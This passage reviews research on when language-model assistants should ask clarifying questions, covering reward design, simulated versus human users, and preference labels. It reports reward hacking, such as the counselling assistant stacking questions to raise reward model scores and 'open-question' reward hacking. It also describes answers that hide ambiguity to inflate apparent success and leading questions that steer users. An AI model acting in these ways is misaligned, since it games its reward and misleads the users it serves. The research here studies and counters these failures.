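During training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the conversations got worse. On MindEval, a test that simulates whole counselling sessions and rates them from 1 to 6, the assistant's rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. This is reward hacking, where a model learns behaviour that raises its reward without improving its work.

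To counter it, the researchers had a second language model read a sample of the assistant's replies every five training steps and look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. Each habit it found then took 0.5 off the reward for any later reply that showed it. The list eventually contained 20 habits. The fifth, asking two or more distinct questions in one turn, was among the most common.

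Without the penalties, over 90% of replies at the end of training showed at least one of the 20 habits. The average reply showed more than four of them, almost three times as many as at the start. Those figures also cover habits such as lecturing the patient about psychology, so they are only an upper limit on how common stacked questions were.

The researchers then tried longer conversations, in which the assistant wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Stacked follow-up questions again appeared on the list of penalized habits, along with routine closing questions such as "Anything else I can support you with?" A habit could be penalized after appearing in only two of the 16 groups of replies in a sample, so the list doesn't show how common each habit was.

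Training on several turns didn't solve the problem, but it also didn't test whole-dialogue labels. The reward model scored each reply using the earlier turns as context, and the assistant's reward was the average of those scores. No score measured whether the patient had benefited by the end, so an assistant could earn a good score for every question without using the answers.

The list is limited evidence because the instructions to the reviewing model mentioned "stacking multiple questions" and formulaic closers as typical flaws, so it was likely to look for them. A later run gives better evidence that the problem is persistent. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that showed a listed habit, and trained the assistant again, but stacked questions still came back.

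Most of these were follow-up questions about the patient's life, which a counsellor is supposed to ask. The reward model had probably learned that good replies often contain a question, and the assistant then overused them. In factual chat, where good replies are usually answers, the same kind of label could discourage questions.

Penalties for questions also need to fit the task. The counselling list included questions of the form "is it more that X, or is it that Y?" because they steer the patient towards the assistant's interpretations. "All medals or only gold?" has the same form, but when clarifying a request, that form makes it as easy as possible for the user to reply.

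The assistant's final MindEval score was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. Language models did the rating, and the penalties raised the scores given by three different models.

Rewarding a question for the information it brings in, rather than for how much a judge likes it, can also go wrong. *InfoPO* (2026) describes a risk it calls "open-question reward hacking". If the assistant earns reward whenever a reply changes what it is about to do, it can ask "Could you tell me more?" and earn reward for a long answer that contains nothing the task requires.

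### Asking only when the answer will help

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing a question only for the improvement it brings to the result. Their method, REVOIR, works while the assistant is running and doesn't require training. On factual questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

1. A language model lists five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
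2. It writes five candidate questions.
3. For each question, it imagines the user's reply under each intent, updates the scores and estimates how good the next answer would be.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of the messages, is better than the expected value of answering now.

The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. For users it hadn't seen before, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points, so the extra questions didn't lead to better results.

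On factual questions, where only messages over the user's word budget are penalized, the penalty again made a large difference. The table shows results for a small Llama model when the first answer ended the conversation. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Questions asked | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Budget of 100 words to read, 50 to write | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Budget of 400 words to read, 200 to write | 5.6 | 0.553 |

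The first two questions added about 0.02 each, and the rest added about 0.004 each. With the values from our medal example, a penalty of 0.1 per question and a reward of 0.9 for a right answer, none of them would have been worth asking. REVOIR asked them because short questions used none of its budget. The strict scoring makes the gains look smaller than they might to a user, since even a model that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.62. But the results show that a sound method for weighing questions still asks too many if the penalty for asking is too low.

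Giving a model more time to think was not a substitute for this method. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at its higher reasoning settings. The researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the request as it stood.

REVOIR takes a lot of computation. With the small Llama model, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for a simple assistant that reasoned briefly before each turn.

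### Telling the assistant what a question costs

A developer can instead train the assistant to adjust to whatever price it receives. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put two numbers in the prompt, the price of a clarifying question (α) and the price of each word in the final answer (β). The reward is

reward = accuracy − α × questions − β × words

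The assistant can ask one question, guess, or give an answer that covers several readings. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so if α is 20, a question is worth asking only if it improves the answer by more than 20 points. In our medal example, the penalty of 0.1 against a value of 0.9 corresponds to an α of about 11.

For training, one language model played the user and another played the assistant, and they held many conversations about each request under different penalties. For each pair of penalties, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the request, then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. As with double-turn labels, averaging across readings keeps a lucky guess from looking like the best choice.

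The table shows how often the trained assistant, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, asked a question in response to factual requests. The researchers gave two Gemini models the same penalties in a prompt, without training them.

| Price of a question (α) | Trained Gemma | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

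The trained model asked fewer questions as the penalty for each question rose, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often at the highest penalty as it did with no penalty. Gemini 3 Flash asked only slightly less as the penalty rose. Telling a model the penalty for a question evidently doesn't guarantee that it will take the penalty into account.

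The trained model was less reliable on individual requests than these averages suggest. When raising the price from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change only 45% of the time on factual requests and 62% of the time on financial tables. Averaged over all prices, it asked a clarifying question on 26% of clear factual requests and 40% of ambiguous ones. Its overall rate of asking can therefore look right even though many of its questions go to users who didn't need them.

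Unlike training with a single fixed penalty, this approach lets one model serve users with different preferences, if the developer knows which penalty to enter. Someone using a voice assistant while driving might accept a question but not a long list of answers, while someone at a desk might prefer the list. Berant and colleagues leave inferring penalties from users' feedback to future work.

### Can simulated users set the price?

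RegretBench, REVOIR and the steerable Gemma model all depend on simulated users, so it matters how closely those users resemble people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked one part of this by having people judge answers that the simulated user had already accepted or rejected. The people saw each recorded conversation, along with what the user had meant, and said whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them.

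| | Simulated user accepted | Simulated user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People found the answer satisfactory | 64 | 10 |
| People found it unsatisfactory | 7 | 8 |

The simulated user agreed with people on 72 of 89 answers, or 81%. Most of the answers were satisfactory, so a simulated user that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 74. Corrected for chance, the agreement (κ) is only about 0.37. The simulated user accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people found unsatisfactory, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 25% to 70%.

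These mistakes would make questions look less valuable if a developer measured success by whether the simulated user accepts an answer. By the figures above, the simulated user accepts 86% of satisfactory answers and 47% of unsatisfactory ones. When a question turns an unsatisfactory answer into a satisfactory one, the measured success rate therefore rises by only about 40 points instead of 100.

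Suppose the assistant's guess about a medal is right 80% of the time and users never correct a wrong guess. A question that always leads to the right answer adds 0.18 to the value of the conversation, but the developer would measure a gain of only about 0.07. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the assistant should ask, but training on the simulated user's verdicts would teach it to guess.

The human judges made mistakes too. In about six of the ten cases where only the simulated user objected, they accepted an answer that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also scored final answers against a reference answer, so these errors didn't directly affect their main results. The simulated user's errors could still affect the number of corrections, since it decided when to make one.

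The choice of user simulator can also affect results as much as the policy being tested. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same customer-service agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5. This 9-point difference could easily hide the benefit of a useful question.

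The same researchers had people carry out 18 of the tasks. On the tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the US. On the tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. The simulation's average error was 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. A penalty for asking questions that was chosen to suit simulated users might therefore suit some real users much better than others.

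Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on similar tasks. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start, cooperated too readily, and changed course quietly instead of objecting when the agent made a mistake. These habits distort the value of a question in different directions. An assistant has little reason to ask users who volunteer everything, and asking looks easier than it is when users always answer patiently. If they rarely object to mistakes, the assistant can't rely on them to correct a bad guess. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones, also warns that simulation can make chatbots look better than they are.

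Developers can make a simulated user less helpful, but they have to decide how unhelpful. When RegretBench's simulated user gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked almost twice as many questions (2.0 instead of 1.1) and found the right intent slightly less often. A policy that is right for one kind of user can therefore be wrong for another, and the benchmark doesn't measure how common each kind is.

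Even a simulator that answered and objected exactly as people do wouldn't show how much a question bothers them. A language model can play someone in a hurry, but the developer has to specify how impatient that person is. The annotators in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' study judged only the final answers, so their verdicts don't show how much the questions bothered people. Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate the number of questions and the effort of answering them, among other qualities, and had the simulators fill in the same survey. Across all the qualities, the simulators' ratings typically differed from people's by about a quarter of the scale, whereas separate groups of people differed by only about 3%.

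## An experiment on how people rate an assistant that asks

Simulated users can't show how a question affects a person, so researchers have to test questions on people. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant that either answered immediately or asked two clarifying questions first. The researchers wrote the questions and answers in advance and planted mistakes in some of the answers, so that they could compare how people rated the two assistants and how carefully people checked each one's answers.

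### Fixing the request and planting the mistakes

The participants were regular users of Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Half of them (90) used the assistant that asked clarifying questions. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds for cycling, renting an apartment in Chicago or booking a dinner for six.

Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the researchers left open. In one scenario, the participant had to choose a smart lock and get it installed within a week, but could either fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. An on-screen brief listed the requirements. Participants pressed a button to send a prewritten request containing them, so nobody's request was vaguer than anyone else's.

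The assistant that asked then offered two options for each of two open preferences, such as fitting the lock yourself or having someone fit it. The software assembled the assistant's response from 72 prepared paragraphs, using one for each part of the decision. If the assistant had asked about a part, the software followed the participant's choice. Otherwise, it picked one of the two options at random.

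The questions therefore improved the answers. We would expect a response to match, on average, 2.5 of a participant's three preferences when the assistant asks questions and 1.5 when it doesn't.

They didn't make the assistant better at meeting the fixed requirements. Everyone received one correct response and two that each broke a requirement. For example, one faulty response followed the participant's wish to fit the lock themselves, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. In the group that answered questions, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. The researchers spread participants evenly over 18 schedules, so each mistake appeared equally often in both groups, and equally often in parts the assistant had and hadn't asked about.

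### Rating the response and rating the assistant

After each response, participants either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. Then they rated how useful the response was. They rated the assistant itself only after all three decisions. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
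|---|---|---|---|
| After each response: it gave useful information | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.15 |
| At the end: the assistant understood what mattered to me | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| At the end: I was satisfied with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| At the end: I needed to double-check the plans | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

The final ratings would give a developer some reason to make the assistant ask questions, but the usefulness ratings alone would give little. This fits the idea that labeling whole interactions rewards questions more than labeling single responses does.

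But the contrast is weaker than the p-values suggest. Questions raised usefulness ratings by about 0.2 standard deviations and satisfaction ratings by about 0.3, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The two ratings also measured different things, since a response can contain useful information without fitting the person's preferences. The better fit did matter to people, who asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of responses when the assistant had asked questions and 19% when it hadn't.

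The experiment also isn't a direct test of preference labels. No participant used both assistants or chose between a question and a direct answer. Unlike judges giving next-turn labels, these participants had answered the questions and seen the result before they rated anything. The final ratings covered three conversations together, and nobody trained a reward model on them.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to collecting whole-dialogue labels. In this study, 130 people each discussed their own health question with two assistants, in random order, and then compared them. One was an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers had trained the other to ask about the user's situation, and 88% of its first replies contained a clarifying question, compared with 8% for the ordinary version.

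People found the assistant that asked questions more helpful, better at understanding their goals and better at tailoring the conversation to them. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would choose next time. So even when users compare whole conversations about their own problems, the label may depend on whether the developer asks which assistant was more helpful or which one they would use again.

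The layout may also have influenced the result. The ordinary assistant had a single column, while the one that asked questions showed its best answer so far in a separate column. People therefore didn't have to wait for an answer while they dealt with its questions. In earlier interviews, though, eight out of ten people preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately and then asked. One of them compared using the version that asked first to talking to a doctor.

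### Less checking and more missed mistakes

In *Is That Clear?*, participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each response before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also evaluated it faster. The questions had already introduced them to some of the options, which may have made the response quicker to read. But these participants also accepted more responses unchanged, 60% compared with 46%.

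Some of that extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses fitted their preferences better. They accepted 76% of correct responses, compared with 61% in the other group, but they also accepted 52% of faulty ones, compared with 39%. The next table divides the faulty responses by where the mistake was.

| Faulty responses | No questions | Mistake in the part not asked about | Mistake in a part asked about |
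|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Participant described the mistake in a request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Participant later reported noticing it | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| Participant later reported noticing it or suspecting a problem | 73% | 68% | 59% |

When the mistake was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, participants who had answered questions described it in 37% of cases, close to the 38% for people who had answered none. When the assistant had asked about that part, they described it in 23% of cases. The difference between 37% and 23% is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the overall difference between the group that answered questions (30%) and the group that didn't (38%) is not. The evidence is therefore stronger that a question makes people miss mistakes on the same topic than that it makes them less careful about everything.

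The figures for noticing are less reliable. Participants reported what they had noticed only after the researchers explained each mistake, so some may have wrongly believed they had spotted it. Among those who said they had noticed a mistake, 24% still left the faulty paragraph unchanged.

Participants accepted 60% of the responses with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and 61% of the correct responses from the assistant that didn't ask. A developer who counted every accepted response as a success would reward the two kinds almost equally, although the first kind contains a mistake, such as a lock that would arrive too late.

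Numerical ratings would not have helped much. Breaking a requirement lowered a response's usefulness rating by an average of 0.35 points out of seven. Participants who answered questions rated responses 0.28 points higher when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. If the average penalty in that group was also 0.35 points, a mistake lowered the rating by about 0.2 points when the assistant had asked about that part and by about 0.5 when it hadn't.

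These penalties are small partly because participants often missed the mistakes. Across both groups, they reported noticing the mistake in 45% of the faulty responses. But even if they marked down only those responses, the average penalty for a noticed mistake was only about 0.8 points.

The researchers used broken requirements in the main experiment because people could find them by comparing the response with the brief. Many real mistakes would be harder to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source. The researchers never told participants to look for errors, and no participant had to use the lock or live in the apartment. People spending their own money might check more carefully.

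If an assistant's questions make it more accurate, users can reasonably check its work less. In this experiment, two thirds of the responses were faulty in both groups, so users had no such reason to check less. With the acceptance rates above, an assistant that asks would have to produce 25% fewer faulty responses to keep users from accepting more of them than they would from an assistant that doesn't ask. Asking about medals could easily achieve that if the assistant often misreads the request. But a user who has just typed "gold" might be less likely to notice that the answer is for the wrong Olympics.

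### Feeling understood without being better served

The researchers suggest two reasons why questions might make people check less. People who have answered a question and seen the assistant use the answer may feel that the topic is settled, or the response may look right to them because it matches what they asked for. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant always followed the answers it received. A further group could answer no questions but still receive responses that matched their preferences, for example because the assistant already had those preferences on file.

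If people are more satisfied only because the responses suit them better, a reward based on satisfaction encourages useful questions. But if being asked is satisfying in itself, the same reward would encourage questions whose answers the assistant doesn't need. CollabLLM's user study doesn't show which is true either, because its participants rated an assistant that changed both the conversation and the finished document.

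In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), participants requested a short document, such as a letter or an email, and answered three questions about it. They then compared a document based on their request and answers with one based on the request alone. They preferred the document that used their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the other in 25, with no preference in five. Everyone had answered the questions before seeing either document, so the experience of being asked couldn't explain the difference.

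The answers may not explain the whole result either, because the instructions for the document that used them also asked the model for "creative original insights". After 36 of the comparisons, users revised one or both documents, and their final preferences were 18 to 13, which is not a statistically significant difference. Most participants (74%) also agreed that answering the questions made them think about their request in new ways, a benefit that a judge comparing only the finished documents would miss.

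Feeling understood is weak evidence that an assistant has helped. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who used a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks felt more understood by their chatbot than people who used a neutral one did. They did not feel significantly more understood by other people or become more intellectually humble. The chatbot made them feel understood through flattery, not clarifying questions. A reward based on feeling understood could therefore favour a question that helps the assistant get the task right, a question that only seems attentive, or flattery.

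### Better questions and more questions

The questions in *Is That Clear?* were probably better than average. The researchers generated 54 candidates with GPT-5 and kept the 18 they rated most likely to affect the recommendation. Participants rated the questions' usefulness at nearly 8 out of 10 on average, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the clarifying questions that users saw. They gave 89 people web search tasks, such as finding information about the city of Bellevue in Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue the user meant and listed several options. A poor one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 at the end of each search session.

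| Questions shown during the session | Average satisfaction | Relevant results saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.9 |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 2.2 |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 1.6 |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 3.0 |
| One after every search, including some good ones | 3.32 | 2.5 |

Users were most satisfied when the system asked only good questions. When it asked a question after every search, they saved more relevant results than users who saw no questions, but were no more satisfied. Individual ratings varied widely, and the paper doesn't mark any of these differences in satisfaction as statistically significant. A larger study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), also found that good questions raised satisfaction and poor ones did harm. But it found that middling questions were harmful too, which doesn't match the 3.63 in the table.

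In *Ask or Recommend* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 196 participants played customers and shopping assistants in 904 typed conversations. When the assistant asked more questions, customers found more relevant products but were less satisfied. Both studies found that extra questions can improve what people find without making them more satisfied.

The shopping study doesn't show that the questions lowered satisfaction, though. The people playing assistants decided when to ask, and they probably asked more when a request was vague or the product was hard to find. Customers might have been less satisfied with those conversations anyway. Their average satisfaction was 4.84 out of 5 when a question followed their opening small talk, but 4.17 when it came after they had responded to an earlier question or recommendation. They also found the product they wanted less often in those later cases,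 67% of the time compared with 95%.

In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users searching for a given product were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. An assistant that followed those answers would seem attentive while leading the user away from what they were looking for.

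## What a dialogue label reveals about what the user wanted

A user who gives a conversation four stars out of five may have got the right answer after a tiresome question, or the wrong answer quickly and in a friendly tone. The rating combines how well the answer fitted what the user wanted with the user's effort, the tone and the length, and nobody can recover all four from one number. With many rated conversations, a developer can estimate how much each factor affects the rating, but only by measuring the fit separately. Ordinary chat has no answer key like NJFun's, so the developer hopes to learn from the label itself what the user wanted.

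A user's acceptance of an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In the experiment with planted mistakes, when the assistant asked no questions, users accepted 61% of correct responses and 39% of faulty ones. At those rates, if we think an answer has a 60% chance of being right, learning that the user accepted it should raise our estimate only to about 70%.

### Users who leave with the wrong answer

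Most users don't rate anything, so a developer may count a conversation as a success unless the user objects. Suppose 100 users send the medal request. Sixty want all the medals and 40 want only the golds, and the assistant always answers "121".

| What the user wanted and did | Users | Counted as | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted all medals, left | 60 | Success | Success |
| Wanted golds, corrected the assistant | 10 | Failure | Failure at first |
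| Wanted golds, left | 30 | Success | Failure |

The developer sees 10 corrections and concludes that the assistant guesses right 90% of the time. The true figure is 60%, because a third of the users who left without correcting it also had the wrong number.

A larger log doesn't help. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right and *q* is the share of wrong guesses that users correct, the apparent success rate is

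1 − (1 − p)q

A million conversations would be enough to measure this very precisely, but many combinations of *p* and *q* give the same result. The next table shows three of them. The last column uses the earlier values for an answer (0.9), a question (0.1) and a correction (0.3).

| Guess is right | Wrong guesses corrected | Apparent success | Value of asking minus value of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
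| 90% | 100% | 90% | −0.07 |
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 25% | 90% | 0.20 |

So the log can't show whether the assistant should always ask this question or never ask it. Repair rates in chat logs have the same weakness.

An assistant can also raise its apparent success without helping anyone. If dropping the words "of all colours" from its answer cuts the share of misread users who correct the assistant from 25% to 10%, apparent success rises from 90% to 96%. Training on that measure would favour answers that hide which reading the assistant chose.

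If the assistant had asked each of the 100 users "All medals or only gold?", and all of them had replied, the log would contain 60 replies of "all" and 40 of "gold". If six of the users who wanted all the medals and four of those who wanted golds had left without replying, it would contain 54 replies of "all" and 36 of "gold". The developer would then know that between 54% and 64% of the users wanted all the medals, since the ten who left could have wanted either. From the corrections alone, the developer can tell only that at least ten users wanted golds, so the share who wanted all the medals could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

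If each question takes away 0.1 of value, 100 questions take away about as much as 11 right answers add. But a developer with a million users could ask a random 100 of them and estimate the share to within about 10 percentage points. The earlier inequalities leave out this benefit because they include only a question's effect on the user who answers it. If the assistant never asks, the developer won't get the answers that could show it should have asked.

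### Asking people about their preferences

Two projects from 2023 and 2024 used questions in this way, to gather evidence about what someone wants. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model interviews a person for five minutes, and then has to predict decisions that the person makes separately. The aim is to minimise the average of

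α × (cost to the person) + β × (mismatch between predictions and decisions)

where α and β set how much each part matters. The experiments held the time fixed and compared the predictions.

The researchers had GPT-4 ask three kinds of question. To learn what someone wanted to read, it could describe an invented article and ask if they were interested, ask a yes-or-no question such as whether they enjoyed reading about health, or ask an open question about their hobbies. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread and on which email addresses a website should accept. People wanted different things, and their answers to the test questions varied about as much as if they had split 77 to 23 on each one.

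After the interview, GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each test question. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers calculated how much the score had improved after each minute, so a method that raised the score quickly did better than one that reached the same score later.

The study had 388 participants, 20 to 30 for each method in each area. Interviewing them generally improved GPT-4's predictions, though for email addresses only the invented examples gave a significant improvement. In all three areas, yes-or-no questions beat a paragraph in which people described their own preferences, although the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. Across all question types, GATE beat the written paragraph in 7 of 10 comparisons that took speed into account. People found the interviews no more mentally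 demanding than writing the paragraph, and often less so.

GATE credited a question only if the answer helped predict what the person later chose, so pleasing the person did not raise the score. This makes the score better evidence of intent than a satisfaction rating, but weak evidence of whether the person would have preferred to skip the questions.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) used three language models to train one of them, the Questioner, to ask better clarifying questions. The Roleplayer played a persona, such as June, who runs a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. The Questioner received June's request but not her persona, and could ask up to three questions. The Oracle, GPT-4, received both the request and the persona and wrote a "gold" response.

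For each request and persona, the Questioner held ten conversations. The researchers kept the one with the highest value of

log p(g | t, s)

where *t* is the request, *s* is the conversation and *g* is the gold response. The probability *p* comes from the Questioner as it was before training. In words, a good conversation is one that makes the ideal answer easier to predict. They then trained the Questioner on the questions from the best conversations and on its own answers to the requests, and repeated the process.

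After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original's on 72% of tasks. When the researchers trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and its win rate fell. When they trained it on the gold responses, its output began to include made-up facts about users, because the gold responses contained details the users hadn't mentioned.

Better questions seem to account for only part of the 72%. Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write both responses, one using the trained model's conversation and one using its own. The trained model's conversations won only 57% of the time after two rounds, and 50% after three. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the answers, which was also the hardest step for Su and Healey's small models.

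The gold responses are also only GPT-4's guess at what each persona would want. Zara, for example, is an astrophysicist in the Andes who sails and receives mysterious letters. Her gold response about preparing for a job interview compares unexpected questions to the letters and tells her to find something as calming as sailing. A real Zara might just want interview tips. The method rewards questions that uncover such details even when they don't matter to the request. It also has no penalty for asking, so it can't teach a model when to stop asking.

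### When the user has only a rough idea

The medal user knows which medals they mean, but someone who wants an "original" essay may not be able to say what would count as original. *Let Me Clarify*, from October 2026, calls descriptions like "original" soft attributes and defines softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations.

To test whether people recognise softness, the researchers first asked 62 people to interpret some descriptions of school essays and rate the softness of others. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations got higher softness ratings (a rank correlation of 0.73). Two coders who grouped the interpretations largely agreed on how many groups each description had. But they often disagreed about which answers meant the same thing, so it was hard to tell what each person wanted even from their explanations.

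The AttriFy system estimates softness by having a language model write ten interpretations and measuring how different they are. If the score is high, AttriFy asks the user a question. If the score is low, AttriFy writes a small program that scores essays for the attribute, and the user accepts or rejects the program. For scores in between, it does both. If the user wants a "novel" research paper, AttriFy might ask whether the method, the field of application or the findings should be novel.

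In a study with 32 people, softness rose after 46% of exchanges and fell after 48%, so answers did not reliably narrow things down. One participant started with "strong reasoning", then added empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and the need to combine findings. The softness score rose from 39 to 62, although the participant had explained more at every step. A clarifying question about a soft attribute can therefore be useful and still leave more to settle than before. A reward that credits a question only for reducing the number of possible readings would penalise such a question.

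Whole-dialogue labels can also depend on the order in which people use the systems. In this study, each participant used AttriFy and a second system that wrote programs at every step, then said which they would choose for a similar task. Of the 28 who had a preference, 20 chose whichever system they had used second. The order predicted their choice better than the system did. Half the participants used AttriFy first and half used it second, so this effect mostly cancels out in the total, but any single label may reflect the order more than the conversation. The second system also talked with users about what they meant, so the study didn't compare asking with not asking.

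People accepted about nine in ten of the attributes that either system proposed. When the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs scored more than half the essays zero. A zero can be correct, but an attribute that rarely applies is not much use for comparing essays. The paper also points out that a user who moves on may be satisfied or may just want to save effort, and its records don't show which. The silent medal users raised the same problem, but here there is no "46" to check the result against.

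### Labels from people who have no settled view

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preference labels don't record a preference at all, whereas this report has so far assumed that people have preferences, even if they can't express them well. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

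To test this, the researchers looked for annotators who had scored the same or very similar material more than once. They used two datasets with scores up to 100, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators scored | Chatbot replies | How harmful a prompt is |
| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 20% | 36% |
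| Inconsistent pairs for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

The two PRISM percentages, "one pair in five" and "more than half for a typical annotator", can both be right if a few annotators had many repeated items and scored them consistently.

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One annotator gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the content contained nothing to have a preference about. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

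We can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these 44 cases, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgement of what people could reasonably care about. Someone who scored the greeting at 10 may have wanted a more useful opening that day. Annotators may also have been careless, although the researchers say the inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks.

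Labels from judges with no view weaken the measured preference for clarifying questions if they are random, and can reverse it if they lean one way. Suppose two thirds of judges have a view and 80% of them prefer the question, while the rest choose at random. The question then wins 70% of comparisons instead of 80%, and its lead in Bradley–Terry score falls from 1.39 to 0.85. If the judges with no view instead choose the other reply because it looks more complete, the question wins only 53%. It would lose if fewer than 75% of the judges with a view preferred it.

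In the harm data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that more inconsistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may partly follow from the scale, because someone who answers at random from 0 to 100 will average about 50, which lowers the overall score wherever careful annotators give high ratings. The researchers didn't test whether people without a settled view favour answers over questions. A developer could test this by showing judges the same pair of replies some days later, in reverse order, and checking whether the changed verdicts favour the answer or the question.

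### Finding out what someone wants, or helping them decide

If some preferences don't exist until someone asks, a question can either draw out a preference the user already has or help them form one. "All medals or only gold?" draws out an existing preference. In the AttriFy study, one participant said a question had prompted their "authentic reflection" and reminded them of what makes a narrative essay captivating. That question may have helped the participant remember what they valued or decide what they valued, and they might not be able to tell which.

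Double-turn labels and most user simulators cover only questions that uncover what the user already wants, because each simulated user has a fixed intent from the start. A user whose idea develops during the conversation has no fixed intent, so the final answer can only be compared with what they think at the end.

The user's final opinion is a reasonable standard if the assistant's questions were fair, but a leading question can earn a high label by steering the user. Suppose 100 people ask for help planning a relaxing holiday and haven't thought about where. If the assistant asked "Beach or mountains?", half of them would choose each. Suppose it instead asks, "A beach holiday, then?" The 50 who would have chosen the beach say yes, and so do 30 of the others, because it sounds fine and saves effort. All 80 get a beach holiday and say it is what they asked for. The transcript shows a clear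 question, a clear answer and a plan that matches it, so a judge who reads all of it will give it a high mark.

The label then records agreement that the assistant helped produce. If beach holidays are also easier for the assistant to plan well, training on such labels will reward it for leading people towards them. The counselling assistant's penalties for questions that steer a patient were meant to prevent something similar.

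A poorly chosen question can also push someone away from what they want. One AttriFy user said the system got stuck on whether they preferred ambiguity or "leaving no loose ends", which didn't interest them at all. Another said it kept returning to facts and structure, which weren't how they recognised honest writing. Both users objected, but someone with a weaker view might have gone along.

Li and colleagues checked whether their interviews had changed what people wanted. They compared the later decisions of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no overall shift. This suggests the interviews had no large effect in one direction. But the comparison used the share of each group that said yes, so if the interviews moved some people towards yes and others towards no, the changes would cancel out. Writing a paragraph also makes people think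 about their preferences, so the comparison group was affected too.

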